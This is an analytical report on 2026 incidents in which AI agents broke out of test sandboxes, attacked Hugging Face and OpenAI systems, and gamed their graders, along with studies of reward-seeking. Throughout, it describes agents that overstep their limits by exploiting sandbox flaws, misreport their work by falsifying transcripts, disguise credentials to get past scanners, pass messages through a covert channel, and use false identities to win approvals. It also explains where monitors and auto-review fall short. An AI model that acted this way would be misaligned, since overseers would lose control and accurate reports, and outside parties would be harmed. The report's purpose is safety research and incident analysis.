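Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at an impossible task. In ten it works honestly and scores 0. In the other ten it probes its surroundings, which succeeds once, scoring 1, and fails nine times, scoring 0. The average score is 0.05, so the successful attempt gets an adjustment of +0.95 and each of the others gets −0.05. The adjustments total +0.5 for the ten probing attempts and −0.5 for the ten honest ones, so training favours probing even though it usually failed.

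Only a shortcut can earn a reward on an impossible task, so if the agent had never probed, all 20 attempts would have scored 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the task.

### A toy case

The effect on a whole set of tasks can look small. In an invented example, 22 of 100 tasks are impossible (the share of ExploitGym that no model has solved), and a model that solves all the others honestly scores 78. Another model solves the same 78 but also probes its surroundings when it gets stuck, and succeeds on a tenth of the impossible tasks. It averages 78 + 2.2 = 80.2.

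Small advantages can compound. Suppose probing starts in 1% of attempts, and each round of training multiplies the odds of probing by the ratio of the two scores, about 1.028. After about 165 rounds, half of all attempts would involve probing. Real training is much less regular, but probing would still become more common as long as it increased reward on balance.

A few changes to the toy case show which remedies would help:

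| Invented case | Honest model | Probing model |
|---|---|---|
| 22 impossible tasks, every shortcut rewarded | 78 | 80.2 |
| Scorer catches half of the shortcuts and gives them 0 | 78 | 79.1 |
| Scorer catches half and deducts a point for each | 78 | 78 |
| Designers repair 20 of the 22 tasks | 98 | 98.2 |

Catching some of the shortcuts weakens the incentive to take them but doesn't remove it, unless the scorer also applies a penalty. Repairing broken tasks helps a great deal, but if even a few remain, probing the environment still scores slightly higher than not probing. Designers could also give credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, but they would have to know which tasks are impossible, and ExploitGym's designers often couldn't tell.

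### What OpenAI found in its training records

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed chains of thought, actions and final outputs from millions of past training and testing runs. It could recognise the relevant behaviour better with hindsight, and it identified new ways the models involved in the attack had gamed their training tasks.

One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original program. It could send inputs to a hidden copy of the library and check whether its own version gave the same outputs. The agent found a weakness in this set-up that let it access the hidden program, which it copied into its answer. The answer earned a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI did not describe this task as impossible, so the agent may have copied the program because that was easier than doing the work.

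Another agent had to publish a post on a social media site that ran inside its test environment. Its instructions required the post to show a particular time for its last update, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser ran with more privileges than it needed, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time. It too received a positive reward, so this case closely fits the mechanism.

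The agent had also done what its instructions literally asked. One person reading the transcript might call this resourceful and another might call it a security breach, but a scorer that only checked the time on the post would not detect either. OpenAI acknowledged that it sometimes wants a capable agent to find hidden efficiencies and shortcuts, which makes the boundary hard to draw in training. Most of the cheating it found was fairly mundane, such as looking up answers on public websites or in the saved history of a code project.

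OpenAI reported that these forms of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of the runs behind the internal-only research model, agents also probed out-of-bounds infrastructure more often. They were particularly likely to do this when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or faulty. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended.

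Some of the behaviour seen in July had already appeared in training. In the May experiment in which an agent left a note asking for a missing protein file, another agent needed the same file and was allowed to browse the web. When its searches failed, it guessed that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face and looked there, using a publicly exposed login token. Two months later, agents used exposed tokens to get into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not report whether the May agent found the file or what score it received, so the episode is evidence that the tendency existed in training, but not that training rewarded it.

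The rise in probing is consistent with rewards strengthening it, but it could have other causes. A model becomes more capable during training, so it may find weaknesses later in the run that it would have missed earlier. It may also work for longer before giving up, which gives it more time to explore. OpenAI also relied heavily on reading chains of thought, so a model that became more explicit about its plans would appear to misbehave more often. OpenAI's examples provide evidence that the trend alone could not, because they show particular out-of-bounds actions earning a reward.

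### Unauthorised communication

The evidence on communication between agents is more mixed. OpenAI found that, in rare cases, agents in training improvised ways to contact one another when the official collaboration tool was switched off. Often an agent first wrote a note into shared infrastructure to store something for itself or to test the system. Other agents found the note, inferred that other agents were present, and began collaborating there. OpenAI gave a hypothetical example, based on what it had seen, of an agent hiding a message in a web address to offer the answer to one test question and ask for the answer to another.

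According to OpenAI, training reinforced this behaviour and probably made it more obvious to agents in July that they could use the package store as a message board. However, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during the run that OpenAI examined. The rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, did rise sharply, though. OpenAI plotted these cases on an enlarged scale, which suggests that they remained a small part of the total.

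The pattern is more consistent with agents learning which messages were useful than with rewards simply making them more talkative, which should have raised the overall rate too. Unlike a test message, a note containing an answer can raise another agent's score. But later agents may also have shared more because there was more to share, since agents were adding to the unofficial message board while the internal-only research model trained.

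### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

An agent can learn a rewarded shortcut without knowing that rewards exist. In the standard example, from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a boat in a racing game pursued reward signals at the expense of other measures of success. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) that the boat was reward hacking but had no concept of a reward. Meinke uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts on it.

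A reward-seeking model may behave well. In one of Meinke's examples, a model notices that it could cheat on a programming task by writing the expected test results directly into its code, but decides against it because a scorer would probably catch the cheating. The same model would cheat if it thought the scorer would be fooled.

The difference affects how far a bad habit might spread. A model that has learned one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, can use it only where there are tests to skip, while one that has learned to work out what the grader rewards can do so on tasks it has never seen. OpenAI's description of the copied library does not show which the agent had learned. The ExploitGym agents are a clearer case of the second kind of learning, because their mistaken belief that there was a judge shaped much of what they did.

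### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

Reward-seeking is hard to test for because a model aiming to satisfy the grader usually acts like one aiming to do the task properly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader. It studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single RL run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

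They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded a certain style of code and users who preferred the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between them:

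gap = (rate of the style when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the grader prefers the opposite).

A model that ignores the grader has a gap of about zero, and one that follows the users has a negative gap. The documents had to include a rival preference because in early trials without one, a model that learned that one party liked a style often assumed that others would like it too. A change in its code therefore did not reveal whom it was trying to please. The researchers used documents instead of a statement in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test.

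The first tests used choices that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the grader conflicted with the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties, the results changed comparatively little during training. The model had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to authority in general. The strength of the trend varied between sets of tasks.

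In another experiment, this one on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing and leaders who valued honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
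| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the 87% was its normal behaviour. Its behaviour changed more when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and it then almost never broke its promise. This shows that the late version could keep its word, but whether it did depended heavily on what it thought would be rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the shorter account by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in a second experiment, in which the model came under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

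The researchers also checked their method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three models, each to please either users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the method correctly identified which party each model favoured. They then tested models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. This training had raised the average gap from 33 to 86 points in a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. A version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned to reward hack less thoroughly.

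These experiments provide better evidence about training than the trends in OpenAI's review, because the researchers changed one belief and observed the effect. The results may not fully extend to the July incident, though. o3 is an older model, the versions tested had no safety training, and breaking a promise in a programming exercise is much less serious than attacking a company. Højmark and colleagues limited their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested and could not rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one party. Nobody has published the same measurement for the internal-only research model.

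*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the same method to Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have released versions from before and after RL with automatically checked answers. One small project on a model with a different training history doesn't refute the finding about o3, but it suggests that RL may not make every model a reward-seeker and that the details of the training matter.

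### Whether the habit spreads to new situations

Training can explain the July attack only if what the agents learned on other tasks carried over to ExploitGym and then to Hugging Face. Several studies from 2026 address this kind of transfer, though none used the models involved in the attack.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes training language models with RL in four games, each with a loophole that its instructions did not mention. In one game the model could tamper with its reward, and in another it evaluated its own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to, which supports the view that a reward and an environment with loopholes are enough to teach this behavior.

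Højmark and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which training on open reward hacking made models behave worse on prompts unlike those in training. One proposed remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents the hack as acceptable so that the model does not learn to associate reward with disobedience. This partly helps but can still have unwanted effects.

Anthropic's system cards, as summarised by Højmark and colleagues, report related signs in its own models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell, which suggests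 that the representation had been helping it score well. But a model can be aware of a grader without being willing to cheat, and neither finding concerns the Claude models in the incidents at Irregular.

Researchers have begun to study which features of training encourage a general habit of exploiting the environment rather than a collection of separate tricks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It is meant to help developers address the cause of a bad trait. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

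As in the toy case, a trick that works in one environment is reinforced only by the rewards earned there. The habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in every environment where it helps, so variety gives it an advantage. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, reached the same hypothesis with a simple mathematical model. In the model, even when reward-seeking starts out very rare, enough variety in the training tasks can make it dominant by the end. The variety needed grows roughly as a power of the initial rarity.

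If this held in practice, it would be inconvenient for developers, because they use varied training to make models more generally capable. Patching individual shortcuts would also not be enough. A developer could remove every loophole it knew about and still reward a model for thinking about the grader, since a model scores well if it correctly predicts what an accurate grader will accept. But this conclusion depends on the theoretical model's assumptions, and the result for Olmo 3 shows that RL does not always have this effect.

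Models deliberately trained to reward hack raise a similar problem. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, another blog post, compares them to the animals that biologists study in place of people. Biologists can check whether a result in mice also holds in humans, but researchers can't yet check their results against the dangerous future models they want to learn about. In the July incident, the original model did exist, but OpenAI shut it down.

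### The missing comparison

To show that training caused the behaviour, OpenAI would need to train the same model twice, once on the original tasks and once on repaired tasks with no reward for known shortcuts, and then compare how often each model attacked outside systems. OpenAI has published no such experiment, and running one on a large model would be expensive. It would be cheaper to test versions of the internal-only research model from different points in its training, using the test that OpenAI has since built to measure how readily a model compromises infrastructure. If later versions compromised infrastructure more often, this would at least connect the trend in training to the behaviour in July. OpenAI stopped running the model on 25 July and moved its weights to restricted storage, so outsiders can't do this work.

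The written findings also contain few absolute rates. OpenAI described cheating and probing as rising and improvised communication as rare, but a rise from one to five runs in 10,000 is very different from a rise from one to five in 100. The figures for probing cover only part of one training run. Without knowing how often the agents encountered faulty tasks, or how often the scorer rewarded an out-of-bounds solution, nobody outside the company can estimate how strong the incentive was.

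The account of what happened in training relies on OpenAI's own review. OpenAI described the work of the independent investigators, METR and Redwood Research, as an assessment of the behaviour "observed during the incident", so training was outside their remit.

That account shows that reinforcement learning rewarded some of OpenAI's agents for exploiting their surroundings. It is reasonable to conclude that the rewards contributed to the increase in such behaviour, since RL is designed to make rewarded behaviour more common and the experiments on o3 and in the four games support this conclusion. That a habit acquired in training led to the attack on Hugging Face is an inference. It is most convincing for the message board, where agents in July did something very close to what other agents had done in training. It is weaker for the break-in itself, because OpenAI has not described a training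 run in which an agent earned a reward by attacking another company.

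## What do the reports show about getting around approvals and other checks?

A model that learns to get around the limits of its training tasks may also try to get around developers' checks on it. The 2026 reports describe many such attempts, but most involved barriers that block an agent or scorers that grade it. They contain much less evidence about approval systems, in which a person, a program or another model must agree to an action before it takes effect.

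### Four kinds of check

An access control, such as a firewall or a password, blocks an agent by a fixed rule. An approval system reviews a proposed action and permits or refuses it. A monitor watches what the agent does and raises an alarm. A scorer grades the result.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, combines a sandbox with an approval policy. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the sandbox determines where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network, while the approval policy determines when it has to ask for approval, for example before acting outside the sandbox.

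Evidence about one kind of check doesn't necessarily apply to another, though people often cite it as if it did. An agent defeats an access control by finding a flaw, which mainly takes skill. To defeat an approval system, it has to mislead the reviewer or find a way to act without asking. A scorer that checks just the result is easier to fool, because the agent only needs an answer that looks right.

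| Episode | Check involved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July agents left their sandboxes through the package store | Access control | They got out |
| An OpenAI model for long tasks published its work on GitHub | Access control | It got out |
| The same model disguised a credential | Automatic scanner | OpenAI did not report whether the model got the data it wanted |
| OpenAI's July agents altered their transcripts | Scorer | The judge they hoped to fool was not running |
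| Claude Mythos 5 used false identities to promote malicious code | Approval by an outside maintainer | The maintainer did not approve it |
| OpenAI's July agents requested private datasets from other people's accounts | Approval of access to outside data | A few requests succeeded |
| OpenAI ran its approval model on records from July | Approval by another model | The agents had never faced this reviewer |

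The table leaves out the incidents at Irregular because the agents there reached the internet through a connection that nothing blocked.

### The model for long tasks

On 20 July 2026, the day before it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI described problems with another unreleased model in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The problems appeared while OpenAI was using the model internally, on a limited scale and under monitoring. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and it had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

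In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit entries on GitHub. The sandbox was supposed to prevent this. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a vulnerability, found one and published its work.

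OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7. The conflicting instructions may explain why the model posted on GitHub, but they don't excuse bypassing a barrier to do so. The model never requested permission to publish there, so nobody had refused it.

In the other case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner detected a login token and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the token so that the scanner would not recognise it. It explained what it was doing, both to the user and in its chain of thought.

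OpenAI concluded that a model working for a long time can learn the blind spots of an approval system. The scanner is a borderline example. Like an approval system, it could block the model's action, but it is closer to an access control because it only looked for a pattern and did not consider whether the action was justified. The episode therefore shows that the model would evade an automatic block, but not that it would deceive a reviewer who could ask what the token was for.

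OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and trained this model to retain them better. OpenAI added a monitor that examines the whole run instead of one action at a time, since a series of steps can be harmful even if each looks acceptable. If the monitor detects a problem, it can pause the session until the user decides whether to continue, so it is partly an approval system.

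To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model started a second Codex session with approval requests and sandboxing switched off, although it could have done the job with them on. This is the post's closest example of a model avoiding an approval system. In another, the model tried without good reason to connect to other employees' machines.

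OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks. The replays suggest that the safeguards helped, but OpenAI gave no counts, and the model may not have attempted the same actions the second time.

### Attempts to fool the scorer

The agents in the Hugging Face incident wrongly but reasonably believed that a judge would read their transcripts. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, which summarises METR's report, pointed out that ExploitGym's public code includes a scorer that penalises an agent for first seeing the flag by an unintended route.

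METR found that at least 20% of the agents whose transcripts it reviewed were clearly interested in tampering with those transcripts. Earlier estimates of around 50% used looser criteria and counted some other kinds of tampering with the scorer. The agents found ways to falsify the recorded results of their actions, which might have made a false solution look genuine. But METR found no sign that any of them had erased an earlier sighting of the flag by 13 July, when its investigation period ended.

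The agents did not try to disguise their chains of thought, even though a judge with the full transcript could have read their plans there. METR isn't sure why, but says the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it.

No judge was running, so the incident does not show whether the agents' methods would have fooled one. It does show that they were willing to try, and other tests of GPT-5.6 Sol found similar behavior. Forkast reports that METR, testing Sol before its release, detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had previously evaluated. METR concluded that it could not treat any of its capability scores for Sol as a robust measurement. That is a serious problem for testers, but the evidence concerns scorers and does not measure how often Sol would evade an approval system.

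### Whether the agents affected the logs

OpenAI reported that it had seen agents try to manipulate the record of their actions, but that none of these attempts affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR and Redwood Research found that agents had falsified the recorded result of an action in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. *The agents used better integrity primitives*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this finding disproves OpenAI's statement.

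Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant that the agents never changed a log after the system had written it. METR found no successful change of that kind either. The agents interfered before the system wrote the log, so it accurately recorded a false result.

OpenAI may instead have meant a separate set of logs that the agents did not reach. METR worked from transcripts that OpenAI supplied and did not examine what OpenAI's monitors receive. But METR guesses that a judge would have read transcripts like the ones METR had, which makes this explanation less likely.

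If the first explanation is right, OpenAI's statement is narrower than it sounds. The agents had not tampered with the stored logs, but a monitor reading those 96 transcripts would still have seen some false results. The LessWrong post therefore goes too far in calling the statement disproved, but it is right that an intact log can still give a false account of what the agents did.

The falsified results probably did little to distort METR's account of the incident. All those METR found were small, obvious tests, such as an agent checking whether a harmless command would return made-up text, and the agents' preparations remained visible in their transcripts. But the figure of 96 is a minimum because METR's search missed some cases, including one by the agent that started the message board. METR acknowledged that a sufficiently ambitious forgery might leave no trace, but it would have expected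 to find some cases of intermediate severity if agents had attempted one. It did not review transcripts from the following week, when agents gained much more control over OpenAI's research systems.

Falsified results could matter more in future. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders need an accurate record of the model's actions, which is the kind of record the July agents were trying to corrupt.

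### Security checks and human reviewers

METR found that agents very often reasoned about how to evade automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. One agent, for example, considered disguising a credential after a scanner had rejected it, much as the model for long tasks had done. These efforts were short-sighted, usually aimed at a check that blocked the agent's next step, and METR did not see more sophisticated attempts to hide evidence.

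Attempts to deceive people were much rarer. In the clearest examples, agents gave innocent-sounding descriptions to malicious changes at Hugging Face. One agent considered keeping a method off the message board, partly to avoid prompting a fix. OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers.

This is mildly reassuring, but the agents expected an automated scorer to decide whether they passed, so they had little reason to deceive a human reviewer at OpenAI. The results therefore don't show how the agents would have behaved if they had needed a person's approval to pass. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, and in one case the model didn't make clear that an agent's misleading description was deceptive.

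### OpenAI's auto-review

Codex users can turn on auto-review, which has another model decide on requests to cross the sandbox boundary that would otherwise need the user's approval. OpenAI reported that sessions using it stop for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval. Claw Times, a news site, quotes OpenAI's concern that an agent may treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome". A separate reviewer has no task of its own to finish, so it has less reason than the agent to approve an action without proper scrutiny.

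OpenAI measured how often auto-review approves actions on a sample of its own Codex use from March 2026. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that needed review. Counting the actions that stayed inside the sandbox, 99.93% of all actions went ahead. Together, the figures imply that only about 8% of actions reached the reviewer:

share reviewed = share of all actions refused ÷ share of reviewed actions refused = 0.07% ÷ 0.9% ≈ 8%.

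Dangerous requests are rare in ordinary use, so OpenAI used synthetic cases to measure how well Auto-review catches them. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers, and 99.3% of prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent.

A miss rate of about 10% matters more when an agent keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of getting through, an agent would succeed about 26% of the time with three attempts and about 64% of the time with ten. Real attempts are not independent, and auto-review limits this risk by stopping a run after repeated refusals. Claw Times reports that after more than half of refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue without involving the user.

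After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran auto-review on a set of the agents' transcripts. These preliminary experiments found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. If it had refused an early step, it might have prevented everything that followed.

But the agents in those transcripts were not facing auto-review, so the test can't show whether an agent that met a refusal would have stopped or looked for a way to make its next request seem harmless. OpenAI also did not publish the number of runs it tested or the share of dangerous actions the reviewer missed.

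The reviewer also doesn't see every action. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature's documentation, warns that the reviewer evaluates only actions for which an agent requests permission to cross a boundary, and that it is not a security guarantee. If an agent in Codex escaped its sandbox through a service it was allowed to use, as the July agents did, some of the early steps might never reach the reviewer. OpenAI did not say whether its retrospective test covered every action or only those that would have needed approval.

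### What the evidence shows about approval systems

The clearest attempts to get around an approval system targeted outsiders. In AISI's test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to deceive a software maintainer whose approval it needed, but failed.

The Hugging Face agents had more success with their requests for private datasets, which they made from other people's accounts. One agent chose an account because it looked well established and so was more likely to get approval. METR does not specify whether a person reviewed each request, but the agents were at least willing to obtain permission under a false identity.

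The agents also set up an informal approval process for one another's actions on the message board. Sometimes they followed it and waited for objections before acting, but one agent proposed a high-stakes step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. By 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys for signing important messages so that others could verify the sender, but at least one agent acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature. The agents sought permission from one another while ignoring the limits OpenAI had set, so following an approval procedure does not by itself show good behaviour.

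None of these cases measures how often a model gets around its own developer's approval system, and neither do the published results for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this model caused fewer misaligned outcomes than the other frontier models tested, but OpenAI ran the comparison without auto-review or its usual rules on when a model must ask for confirmation. Removing these checks makes the comparison between models fairer, but the results then can't show how often a model gets around them. A September update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

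OpenAI does not appear to have published how often its models evade auto-review when it blocks them. It could measure this by giving persistent agents impossible tasks with auto-review switched on, then counting how often they stop, mislead the reviewer or find a way to act without asking. Until a developer publishes such a test, the evidence that models will defeat approval systems comes mostly from how they behave towards other kinds of check. That behaviour is a good reason to expect attempts, but little basis for estimating how many would succeed.

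## Why were the incidents noticed late, and what was changed?

OpenAI's staff saw an agent using the unofficial message board more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and they had further warnings in June and early July. Anthropic had no such warnings, but its records contained evidence of its models' intrusions for months before anyone read it. Both companies have since isolated their tests more strictly and monitored them more closely, but there is little public evidence of how well the new measures work.

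### OpenAI's missed signals

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The sequence of events comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Not disclosed |
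| 27 June | Scanning inside its research network | Traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | An outage, then signs that someone had taken over the package store | Rebuilt the store and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of an intrusion | Asked whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity in its research systems | Investigated, and began stopping ExploitGym the same day |

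The sighting in May came early enough that acting on it could have made a large difference. According to Willison's timeline of OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, a security conference, the company began training a "highly persistent" experimental model about two weeks later, on 11 June, with access to the package store and to messages from earlier models. This model apparently went on to lead the attack.

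On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert after detecting a port sweep, a scan for network services that accept connections. Responders found that ExploitGym agents were using the package store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. This diagnosis was correct and came two weeks before the break-in, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents had become administrators of the store the evening before the alert, and two days after it they were running their own commands inside the store.

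The diagnosis apparently didn't reach the leaders responsible for incident response, who did not know about the message board when the store failed a week later. Their staff made repairs that would have made sense against an outside attacker. But the attacks were coming from OpenAI's own test, so resuming it gave the same model another chance to find a way out.

Even after the tool raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, responders did not begin shutting down the runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage and took control of the machine that hosted the package store. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI did not report that the agents used these credentials, but an intruder who had them might be able to interfere with the system meant to detect intruders.

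In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) judged OpenAI's monitoring inadequate because it failed to alert the researchers running the test. That criticism is fair for the days of the break-in. In June, however, the monitoring worked but staff misjudged what it had found, so better detection alone would not have solved the problem.

### Two accounts of the discovery

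According to OpenAI, the alert on 19 July at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. The connection emerged the next day through the stolen credentials that both companies had found. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's package store and the outside account where the agents had stored files.

*OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, a Reuters story carried by CTech, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Two of them said OpenAI realised its agent was responsible for the breach only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July. Two people also said staff found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18–19 July, but Reuters could not establish what prompted them to look. OpenAI said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but declined to specify them.

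The accounts largely agree on the dates, but they don't establish whether OpenAI's own alert or the victim's public statement started the search. OpenAI's later report identifies the alert and gives its time, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this part of its account. METR's work did not cover OpenAI's investigation process.

On either account, OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the attack on Hugging Face. The alert was about later attacks on OpenAI's own network, so if the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might not have discovered its role without outside help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote after OpenAI's announcement that his company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated (Fox Business, *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*).

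Reuters' sources also described earlier warning signs. Agents had left notes explaining how to escape OpenAI's constraints, and one person said monitoring systems had become disconnected in earlier tests. OpenAI's technical report confirms that agents exchanged methods on the message board but does not mention disconnected monitoring.

### Records that nobody had read

The earliest of the three Claude incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July dates from April. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and had found all three incidents by the next day. Most of the evidence was therefore easy to find once someone looked, although this search missed the January incident.

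Before July, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Six of the 141,006 runs in the July review involved an intrusion, so a random sample of 10%, for example, would have had about a 47% chance of including even one of them:

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47.

Similarly, OpenAI's monitoring of chains of thought had concentrated on employees' use of coding agents, not on training and testing. Anthropic had also built monitoring for its internal coding agents and acknowledged that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Both companies monitored their everyday agents more closely than the agents they had asked to attack software with the usual safeguards off, and relied on the sandbox to compensate for the weaker monitoring.

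Anthropic relied on a partner, Irregular, and neither company checked every possible internet connection before the tests began. Anthropic later acknowledged that such a check, or monitoring during the runs, would have helped reveal the mistake sooner.

The volume of records makes incidents harder to notice. Four people told Reuters that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, which produce data too quickly for employees to follow everything. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to analyse roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, but it was trying to reconstruct a complicated attack. Anthropic's one-day search shows that finding runs that have gone badly wrong can be much easier than explaining them.

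AISI detected its own incident sooner. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and on 28 July a security alert flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI treated the agent's behaviour as a reason to stop, which OpenAI's staff had not done in June.

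AISI still noticed the incident partly by luck. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, and AISI's general security monitoring happened to detect the traffic. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and it acknowledged that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

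### AISI's study of cheating

AISI had published evidence of the problem only days before its incident. In its July study of cheating, an AI monitor read agents' reasoning and actions in capture-the-flag tasks and marked any attempt to go outside the scope or break a rule. The researchers refined the monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against human-identified examples of cheating.

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
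|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that each model had 475 runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's count as 67 of 475, and the other percentages are consistent with the same total. With that many runs, chance could easily move each rate by two or three percentage points, so the order of the three OpenAI models is weak evidence of real differences between them. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating and concluded that training methods matter a great deal, but five models from two developers are limited evidence for that conclusion.

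In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and failed, but AISI believes it could have succeeded against weaker security.

AISI also tested whether models would admit to cheating when asked. The models did not admit it consistently, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it. They may have misunderstood the rules, so a denial isn't necessarily a lie, but asking a model whether it cheated is still an unreliable way to find cheating.

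Reading the chain of thought did not always reveal cheating either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 had written no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of its cheating cases, because it controls how much it writes before each step. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of its cases. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it could not see their full reasoning.

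OpenAI's experience seems to contradict this, since it found that its models were "highly explicit" in their chains of thought when they tried to deceive the scorer. This may be because OpenAI found much of the misbehaviour in its records by reading chains of thought, which favours cases in which the model wrote down its plans. But that can't be the whole explanation, because METR chose most of its transcripts by whether the agent had used the message board, and those agents were often explicit too.

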